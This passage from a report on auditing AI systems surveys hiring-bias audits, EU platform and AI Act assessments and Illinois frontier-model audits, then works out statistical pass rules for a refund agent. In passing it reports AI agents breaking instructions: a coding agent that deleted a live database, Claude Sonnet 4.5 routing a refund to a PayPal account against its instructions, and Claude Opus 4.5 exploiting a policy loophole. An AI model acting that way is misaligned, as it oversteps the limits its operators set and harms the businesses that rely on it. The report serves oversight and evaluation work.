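| EU Digital Services Act | An independent auditor, every year | The Act's duties, sometimes through benchmarks that the platform defines | Mostly process | First reports late 2024 |
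| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself | Quality management, technical documentation, "appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Mostly process | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | The organisation's management system for AI | Process | Rules for certifiers since July 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Legal requirements for the developer's safety framework | Process | From January 2028 |

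Most of the evidence comes from audit reports that large platforms and New York employers have published. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI have not taken effect, and the Illinois audits have not started.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. The city enacted it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

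The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the software advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the software advances 50% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84. The auditor makes the same comparison between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations such as Black women and white men.

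This is a performance criterion, and it is fairly easy to measure because employers tend to keep records of whom they advance. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so auditors have no standard for judging the result, and an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law does not adopt even the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. The law's drafters expected candidates to avoid employers who published poor ratios, which would lead employers to look for fairer software.

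Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the department's rules, software meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

Suppose two employers rent the same software. One weights the software's score at 40% and the interview and references at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights the interview at 40% and the score at 30%, so it probably doesn't. Someone who sees only the two job advertisements cannot tell which employer uses which weighting.

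### What 391 employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 a notice, including 11 that had published both.

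These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

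The search came only four months after enforcement began, and the sample favoured employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Later or broader searches might find more, but a missing report would be just as hard to interpret.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion interview study by Groves and colleagues, which *Null Compliance* summarises, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, of the hiring tools on the market violate that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a system covered by the law and then declined to publish the results.

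The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, and a single low ratio is enough for a tool to violate the rule. The nine low ratios could all belong to one tool or be spread over nine. The auditors were also speaking from experience, without a count anyone could check.

Employers have a reason to hide bad results. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation, so one violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal agency or a rejected candidate win a discrimination case, which might cost the employer much more. The researchers know of one employer that published ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed the report. They could not establish why, and the employer did not reply to them.

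Adding a limit of 0.8 to the law would give auditors a proper criterion, but it would also give employers more reason to keep failed audits private. The city has no central register of audits. If auditors had to send every report to one, employers would find it harder to withhold unfavorable results.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city department had found one. The possible violations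 would still need confirmation, and one company may account for several of them.

The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Cornell researchers had run into the same problem two years earlier. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt also report that staff took in complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records, did little proactive enforcement and did not adequately review the published audits.

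The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but how much that will help depends partly on its powers. *Null Compliance* describes the law as relying on complaints and giving the department no power to start its own investigations. Candidates can rarely complain about software they don't know is being used. If the department cannot demand records from employers that stay silent, better complaint handling will help only when someone complains.

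New York's experience is therefore little evidence against performance criteria as such. Auditors could calculate the ratios, and some results were apparently bad enough to embarrass the auditors' clients. The law's weaknesses were its definition of which systems need an audit, its lack of a limit on the ratios, and its enforcement.

### What auditors could see

Auditors also had limited access. Most employers rent hiring software from a vendor that trains and maintains the model, but the law imposes duties only on employers. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the software. The auditor of the refund agent is in a similar position because the shop also rents its model.

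Auditors can still calculate impact ratios, the law's measure, in these conditions because the calculation requires only the decisions and the candidates' demographic data. But they can no longer explain a bad ratio or predict whether it will recur after the vendor's next update.

Even the ratios can mislead, because the rules let an employer combine its data with those of other employers that use the same model. Suppose two employers each consider 1,000 men and 1,000 women and advance half of the men. The first advances 50% of the women and the second 35%. The combined rate for women is 42.5%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85, while the second employer's ratio is 0.70. A candidate who read the combined audit would see nothing wrong with either employer.

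When a group is small, a single decision can change its ratio substantially. If the leading group's rate is 50% and the software advances eight of 20 candidates from another group, the ratio is 0.80. One more rejection lowers it to 0.70. The rules therefore allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The published reports omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. One report, by the audit firm Holistic AI on the property company Lendlease, gave no ratios by race or ethnicity.

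*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and produce reports that no one can properly compare. Auditors have also complained about the rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino draw on audits they collected and on their work building compliance software at the audit firm Eticas.ai. They write that data requirements, data reliability, the choice of metrics and the inclusion of demographic groups need attention, and they offer their experience to other cities drafting similar laws.

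Pilot audits give some idea of what auditors can do when an organisation cooperates. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined an algorithm that DUO, the Dutch government's education agency, had used to profile students. The auditors used an "unsupervised" tool, which sorts people with similar records into clusters and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats differently. The tool does not need data on anyone's ethnicity, so it can help when privacy law or missing records keep that data from auditors. People then have to judge whether any difference it finds amounts to discrimination.

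The Dutch auditors published their work partly because organisations do not always have to disclose audit reports, which makes it hard to learn what a good audit involves. Pilots have their own bias, however, because organisations that agree to take part, like the two in Kim and colleagues' trials, may be better run than others, and they have less reason to obstruct an auditor than an employer facing a lawsuit has.

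### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. These companies use machine learning to rank posts, target advertisements and remove illegal content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also made DSA audits one of the starting points for assessing AI systems built into such platforms.

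The auditor gives an opinion on the platform's compliance with each duty. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and the auditor must recommend improvements unless it is positive without comments. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer instead.

Nineteen providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024. According to Compact (2026), every report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion. But the audit firm KPMG (2026) found that only 11% of opinions in that round were negative, while 72% were positive and 17% were positive with comments. In the second round, which most providers published in late 2025, 6% were negative, 79% positive and 15% positive with comments. Content moderation received more negative opinions than any other area in the second round, and many platforms still had problems with their terms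 and conditions, transparency reports and procedures for users to report illegal content.

KPMG describes this as a steady improvement in outcomes. Platforms may well have corrected faults that the first auditors found, but the percentages would also rise if auditors or platforms adopted easier tests. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that some of the benchmarks for compliance came from the platforms themselves.

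For example, the DSA requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content in a timely manner. A platform might define "timely" as within ten days and meet that target 98% of the time. An auditor who accepts the definition will give a positive opinion, but an auditor who thinks two days is reasonable may give a negative one. The criterion concerns results that the auditor can measure exactly, but the company under audit has decided what counts as good enough.

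The most ambitious duties in the Digital Services Act, in Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that the first auditors mostly checked process. They checked whether a platform had a documented procedure for assessing risks, a countermeasure linked to each risk, and paperwork that matched the Act's formal requirements. Most opinions were positive or positive with comments, and only X, formerly Twitter, received negative ones.

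These audits had the same weakness as the early HACCP inspections of meat plants. Process criteria are probably unavoidable here, because there is no agreed way to measure how much a recommendation algorithm harms an election. But an auditor could still check whether a platform's countermeasures work, for example by asking for the results of trials in which only some users see a changed ranking. Those results would be much stronger evidence than a document that mentions a countermeasure.

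Auditors also issued four disclaimers on these duties, for providers that the European Commission was already investigating. Auditors have good reason not to pre-empt an official decision, but the disclaimers left people relying on the audits without a conclusion on some of the platforms that regulators had the most serious doubts about.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI for purposes such as hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before putting such a system on the market, the company that developed it, which the Act calls the provider, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

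For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules on matters such as design procedures, verification and the handling of modifications. It then compares the technical documentation with the requirements for the AI system. Finally, it verifies that it designs, develops and monitors the system as documented.

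Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, sometimes need an outside check. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets a provider that has fully applied the relevant official standards either check itself or use a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority. If the standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body, which assesses its quality management system and technical documentation. AI in regulated products follows the existing procedures for those products, some of which involve a notified body.

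The same hiring tool could thus face almost opposite checks in New York and the EU. In New York, an outsider measures the tool's results without judging them, while in the EU, the provider judges its own compliance, mainly by examining its procedures and documents. The EU check is an audit in the strict sense only if the people who carry it out are independent of the team that built the system.

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure it. The article sets no numerical threshold, and a single threshold would hardly suit both a tool that sorts job applications and one that helps to run a power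 grid.

If the instructions declare that a tool classifies 95% of applications correctly, an outside auditor can test that claim, but they need to know which applications the provider used and who decided what was correct. "Consistent" is ambiguous for a stochastic system. It could mean that the tool gives a candidate the same score every time, or that its overall error rate stays steady while individual scores vary. A provider could satisfy one reading and fail the other. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually settle such questions.

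### Postponed duties and late standards

The EU planned to apply its requirements for high-risk AI from August 2, 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators mainly cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They judged that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs more than was justified.

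Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. A hiring tool that a company launches in 2027 and barely changes could therefore stay in use for years without a conformity assessment.

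The missing documents are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standards are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an auditor can check.

The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. A timetable from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 the organisations adopted what they called exceptional measures, including using a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the new target.

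The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It became applicable on October 14, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how providers set up and maintain a quality management system, so its criteria concern process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will cover risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects.

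A process standard understandably came first, because quality management has a long history in other industries and much the same procedures can serve a bank and a hospital. To define adequate accuracy, experts have to decide what to measure for each use. But a provider with only this standard to follow has detailed instructions for organising its work and very little guidance on how often its system is allowed to be wrong.

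Because the requirements do not yet apply, no one can say how well providers will assess themselves. The Act lets the Commission extend checks by notified bodies to the other listed purposes. Before doing so, it must consider how effective self-assessment has been at preventing harm and whether enough notified bodies could take on the work. Postponing the requirements also delays the evidence the Commission needs for that decision.

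### Certificates for AI management systems

Organisations that want an outside check sooner can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The certificate covers this management system and does not include an error rate for any product.

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. ISO (2025) says auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular difficulties with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. The standard covers technical competence, conflicts of interest, audit duration and surveillance after initial certification. A competent certifier should notice a serious gap in a shop's test set, but only if the audit allows enough time to examine the set.

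Certification may also help check products. ISO notes that organisations can build the requirements for certifiers into wider schemes for assessing AI products, processes or services. Someone would still have to write the product criteria, which for the refund agent would include a limit on wrong payments.

### Illinois and the developers of frontier models

On July 7, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The audit requirement in the law, Senate Bill 315, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and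 New York have similar transparency laws but do not require independent audits.

The law requires these developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover subjects including risk assessment, countermeasures, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. It must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and makes sure that staff carry out the framework, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

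Process criteria suit audits for catastrophic risk better than audits of hiring software, because catastrophes are too rare for auditors to judge a system by counting them. Auditors can instead examine whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether anyone had the authority to stop a release. Proposals for different levels of assurance suggest how deeply auditors should look.

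Summaries of the law differ slightly on what the auditor checks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as compliance with the Act's framework requirements, while Carahsoft, a technology vendor, describes it as compliance with the developer's own framework. In practice the two overlap, because the Act requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Each developer chooses most of the commitments in its framework, on subjects set by the legislature.

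This arrangement gives every developer a reason to make vague promises, the same risk that the platforms' benchmarks carry under the DSA. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each new model can help make biological weapons and to withhold any model that exceeds a stated score. Its auditor can look up the score and the release date. If another developer promises only "appropriate testing", its auditor can fault it for little except doing no testing at all. The more specific developer is therefore easier to catch in a breach.

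Illinois has avoided some of New York's mistakes. Its revenue threshold is far easier to check than the weight an employer gives to a score, and there are few companies to watch. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for companies of this size, so developers may worry more about the published findings than the fines.

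Developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year, and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. An auditor reviewing a full year may therefore find several versions of a framework, and has to establish which commitments were in force when the developer released each model.

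## Turning a written requirement into a statistical pass rule

The shop requires that the agent shall not issue a refund that the returns policy forbids. "Shall not" suits the old refund program because an engineer can check its code by reading it. With a stochastic agent, one wrong refund breaks the requirement, but no number of correct refusals can prove that the agent meets it, because the next run may go differently.

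The verdict would also depend on how long the auditor kept testing. An agent that wrongly pays one excluded request in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 tests without an error, but less than a 1% chance with 5,000 tests, so a shop that wanted to pass would ask for a short test. A pass rule avoids this by restating the requirement as a limit on a measured rate, with a population, a confidence level and a number of tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends criteria of this kind for AI agents, such as success on at least 95% of runs.

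### Writing the rule for the refund agent

The auditor starts by defining the event to count. The agent might pay a forbidden refund, promise one without paying it, or try to pay and fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome: an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the event is a forbidden refund that appears in the payment service's records. Promises need a separate rule because they can also cost money. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. Breaches of procedure need a separate rule too. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the example of issuing a refund before verifying the customer's identity. Even if that customer is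 entitled to the refund, someone who isn't could exploit the same gap.

The definition should also settle borderline cases before testing starts. When Claude Opus 4.5 took a test based on an airline's booking policy, it found a loophole that got the customer a better result, and the test scored this as a failure. Anthropic recommends writing each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two of the shop's managers disagree about whether "never really worked for me" reports a fault, the shop needs to rewrite the policy before anyone tests the agent.

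The population is the set of requests that the rate describes. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 requests a year, the policy excludes 5,000 of them, and the agent wrongly pays 50 of those. Its error rate is 0.05% of all requests but 1% of excluded ones. If the limit is 0.1%, the agent passes when all requests are counted but exceeds the limit tenfold when only excluded ones are. Excluded requests are the better population because the agent can make this mistake only on them. The auditor should draw them from real traffic where possible, including messages from customers who lie.

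The unit could be a run, a task or a customer. A task is one scripted request, and a run is one attempt at it, so 30 scripts run 100 times each produce 3,000 runs but cover only 30 situations. If the agent pays a given request 0.1% of the time, a customer who makes ten separate attempts has about a 1% chance of getting the money. The simplest unit for the shop is one conversation, if the shop sends repeated requests about the same order to an employee.

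Statistics cannot supply the tolerated rate. A limit of 0.1% would allow about five wrong refunds a year among the 5,000 excluded requests, or $500 if the average refund is $100. The shop may accept that, but a bank might not accept the same rate of wrong transfers.

A confidence level of 95% means that an agent whose true error rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of complying. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the shop. If the auditor finds no errors in 200 conversations, the agent has not been shown to exceed the 0.1% limit, but it doesn't pass either, because 200 conversations are too few to show that its error rate is within the limit. The limit and the confidence level determine how many tests are needed.

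An overall limit can hide a problem that affects few customers. If 100 of the 5,000 excluded requests are in Spanish, and the agent wrongly pays four of those and one of the other 4,900, its error rate is exactly 0.1% overall but 4% in Spanish. The rule therefore needs limits for subgroups, and New York's impact ratios have no such limits. Subgroup limits usually have to be looser, because a small subgroup has fewer cases to test.

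Severe errors need separate treatment too. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations by severity, from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, and multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits high-severity violations in 1% both get a risk of 0.01. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but averaging within safety can hide them too. The shop could class a refund as severe if it exceeds $500 or goes to an account other than the one the customer paid from. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund for a credit-card purchase to a PayPal account, against its instructions.

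With these choices and a named judge for each part, the requirement becomes:

> When a customer requests a refund that the returns policy excludes, the agent pays it in no more than 0.1% of those conversations. The test must show this with 95% confidence on a random sample of real requests, and a rate of no more than 1% in each language. The agent fails if it makes any severe wrong refund during the test. Code checks dates, amounts and accounts, and two trained reviewers judge whether the customer described a fault.

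An agent that refuses everyone would satisfy this rule. Anthropic advises testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it shouldn't, so the shop also needs a limit on how many valid claims the agent refuses.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Reviewers are expensive, so the shop may want another model to judge the transcripts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for the judge's errors. The new limit is F + (T − F) × the old limit, where T is the share of real failures that the judge flags and F is the share of correct results that it flags. People estimate T and F by labelling a sample of results.

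A limit as low as 0.1% needs a judge that almost never flags a correct refusal. If a judge catches 90% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 1% of correct refusals, the adjusted limit is 1% + 89% × 0.1%, or about 1.09%. In 10,000 conversations, an agent exactly at the limit would produce about 109 flags and a perfect agent about 100, a difference that chance could easily hide. People can recheck every flag to remove the false alarms, but they would still miss the 10% of wrong refunds that the judge didn't flag.

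Fixed answer keys can be wrong as well. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark, agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Rabanser and colleagues tested only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, reporting that earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

### Why average accuracy is too little

Average accuracy is the share of all requests that the agent handles correctly. Because the policy excludes only 5% of requests, an agent that paid every customer would score 95%. The average counts wrong payments and wrongly refused claims together, so it mostly reflects how the agent handles valid claims, which are far more common.

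It also hides how errors are spread across tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Rabanser and colleagues wrote for the US standards agency, contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. If the refund agent fails only when a customer mentions a lawyer, the shop can send those conversations to an employee. The shop can't do this if the errors could occur in any conversation.

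Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Researchers who test code-writing models use pass@k because a programmer can run several drafts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets one answer and expects it to be right. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and its runs are independent, its pass@10 is almost 100%, but its pass^10 is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

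For excluded refunds, the agent succeeds by refusing. Pass^10 is then the chance that it refuses all ten attempts, and 1 − pass^10, which is 65% in this example, is the chance that a customer who tries ten times gets paid at least once. Pass@10 would count the agent as successful even if it refused once and paid nine times.

Testers can estimate pass^k from more than *k* runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Testers then average the estimates across tasks.

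### Repeated runs of computer-use agents

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%. Its result therefore varied between runs on roughly two tasks in five.

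An auditor who wants to know pass^k has to repeat the tasks, because they cannot calculate it from the average success rate. In a separate comparison, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on 57.6% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 19% of tasks (0.576 cubed). The actual figure was 45.4%, because the agent nearly always succeeded at some tasks and nearly always failed at others.

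To look for causes, the researchers also removed the randomness from three smaller models. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for two of them but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the scoring program would check, the GPT-5 agent's share rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and the two other leading models also improved. Some of what looked like unreliability was therefore a mismatch between the instructions and the scoring. An auditor could likewise misjudge the refund agent by applying a meaning of "faulty" that the shop never wrote into its instructions.

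### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers then tested the models with reworded requests, simulated technical faults and changed data formats.

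The twelve metrics fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same result, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness covers how well the agent performs when requests are reworded, faults occur or formats change. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the tasks it gets right. Safety covers how often the agent breaks constraints and how serious the breaches are.

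Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and barely any on GAIA. Most models handled technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models violated far fewer constraints, and the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

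To apply the study's measure of outcome consistency to the refund agent, the tester takes *p*, the share of runs that succeed, for each task and calculates (2*p* − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. If the agent approves the same request in three runs out of five, *p* is 0.6 and the score for that task is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four out of five gives 0.36, and five out of five gives 1.

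An agent that fails all five runs also gets a consistency score of 1, so one that pays the same forbidden refund every time counts as perfectly consistent. The score can help an auditor work out why an agent fails, but it cannot replace a limit on wrong refunds. Five runs also overstate the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that decided by coin toss should score 0, but sometimes all five tosses match, and its average score over many tasks would be 0.2.

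The study gives good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about how large the gap is in a real business. It covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and uses a single set of supporting software for each. A language model judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The size of the gap matters little to the shop's auditor, who has to repeat the shop's own tasks anyway.

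### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

Two auditors can study the same results and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different measures. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. As Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it had rated as high risk, differed by race. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

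Invented figures for two groups of 1,000 defendants show how both claims can hold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500, of whom 300 reoffend (60%) | 200, of whom 120 reoffend (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500, of whom 100 reoffend (20%) | 800, of whom 160 reoffend (20%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

People with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the tool passes a calibration rule. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to be rated high-risk, so the tool fails a rule that requires equal false positive rates. Improving the tool would not remove this conflict unless its predictions became perfect. As long as the tool is calibrated and some people rated high-risk do not reoffend, the group with more reoffending will have the higher false positive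 rate.

Vadlamani and colleagues report that the auditing tool AVOIR confirmed both sides' claims, each under that side's own definition of fairness. More data would not have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about which error mattered. An auditor should therefore get the client to choose and justify a measure before anyone sees the results, as Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) advise for fairness in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*. Otherwise the shop could compare several measures afterwards and report one its agent passes.

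### Requirements that resist measurement

Some requirements have no agreed definition of the event to count. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, contrasts a ban on listed words, which a simple program can enforce, with a ban on hateful speech, which requires a judgement about meaning. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, is even harder because researchers are still working out what it includes. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly complain that much AI safety research assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

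The shop may want its agent to treat customers with empathy, and Anthropic's sample test for a refund conversation asks a model to judge whether it did. The auditor can report how often trained reviewers found the agent's replies empathetic and how often they disagreed. If the reviewers disagree on 5% of conversations, the auditor cannot support a claim that the agent lacks empathy in no more than 0.1% of them.

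It sometimes helps to break a vague requirement into parts. Fairness, for example, can be broken into refusal rates and appeal rights. These parts do not cover everything people mean by fairness, so the audit opinion should name the measures and avoid calling the agent "fair". Process criteria may be the only way to assess what the measures leave out.

### When ordinary code can enforce a strict rule

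A strict "shall not" is still possible when ordinary code controls the action. Many companies instead put the rule in the model's instructions, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement because it depends on the model following them. Baracaldo cites a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested the alternative on airline tasks from a newer version of *τ-bench*. The benchmark's booking software carries out any properly formatted command, even one the airline's policy forbids. The researchers added four checks in ordinary code. Each check compares a proposed command with the booking records and blocks it if it breaks a particular rule. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks solved in all five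 runs rose from 8% to 26%. Repeating the test with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain in the success rate. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

The checks varied greatly in quality. One that blocked forbidden cancellations was right all 161 times it acted, while one for baggage was right in only 2 of 42 cases. Code that gives the same answer every time can still encode the policy wrongly, so an auditor has to test the checks too. The researchers tested the checks on the same tasks they used to write them, so the results may look better than they would on new tasks.

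Such code can enforce a rule only if the records show whether the rule applies. For the refund agent, it can block late refunds with no fault report, payments that exceed the purchase price, and payments to a different account. The auditor must confirm that the agent has no other way to make payments and that a payment stops if the check crashes. The checks in Reddy and colleagues' experiment let the command through in that case, which is reasonable for research but unsuitable for a strict rule. The guarantee also depends on accurate data, so the courier's late records could still let forbidden refunds through.

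Customers' fault reports are harder to check. *NOMOS* (2026) describes automated checks that accept facts only from software tools and the user's messages, not from the model's own claims. These checks stop the agent from inventing a fault report, but a customer can still invent one. Another model can check the conversation for signs of a false claim, as in *PolicyGuard*, but *PolicyGuide* (2026), which uses a similar method, describes its checker as "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee". The auditor therefore needs a statistical rule for whatever passes through such a checker.

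Code can enforce part of a requirement, leaving statistical tests to cover the rest. If 4,000 of the shop's 5,000 excluded requests come after day 30 with no fault report, code can block them all. The original limit allowed five wrong refunds a year, and all five can now fall among the remaining 1,000 requests. The limit for those requests therefore rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which takes far fewer tests to demonstrate.

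## How many tests a claim needs

The shop's pass rule requires 95% confidence that wrong refunds occur on at most 0.1% of excluded requests. If the tests are independent, those two figures determine how many the auditor needs, but making the tests independent is harder than calculating that number.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the agent wrongly pays a randomly chosen excluded request with probability *p*. It gets through one test without an error with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent exactly at the limit, *p* is 0.001, and the rule allows it at most a 5% chance of passing:

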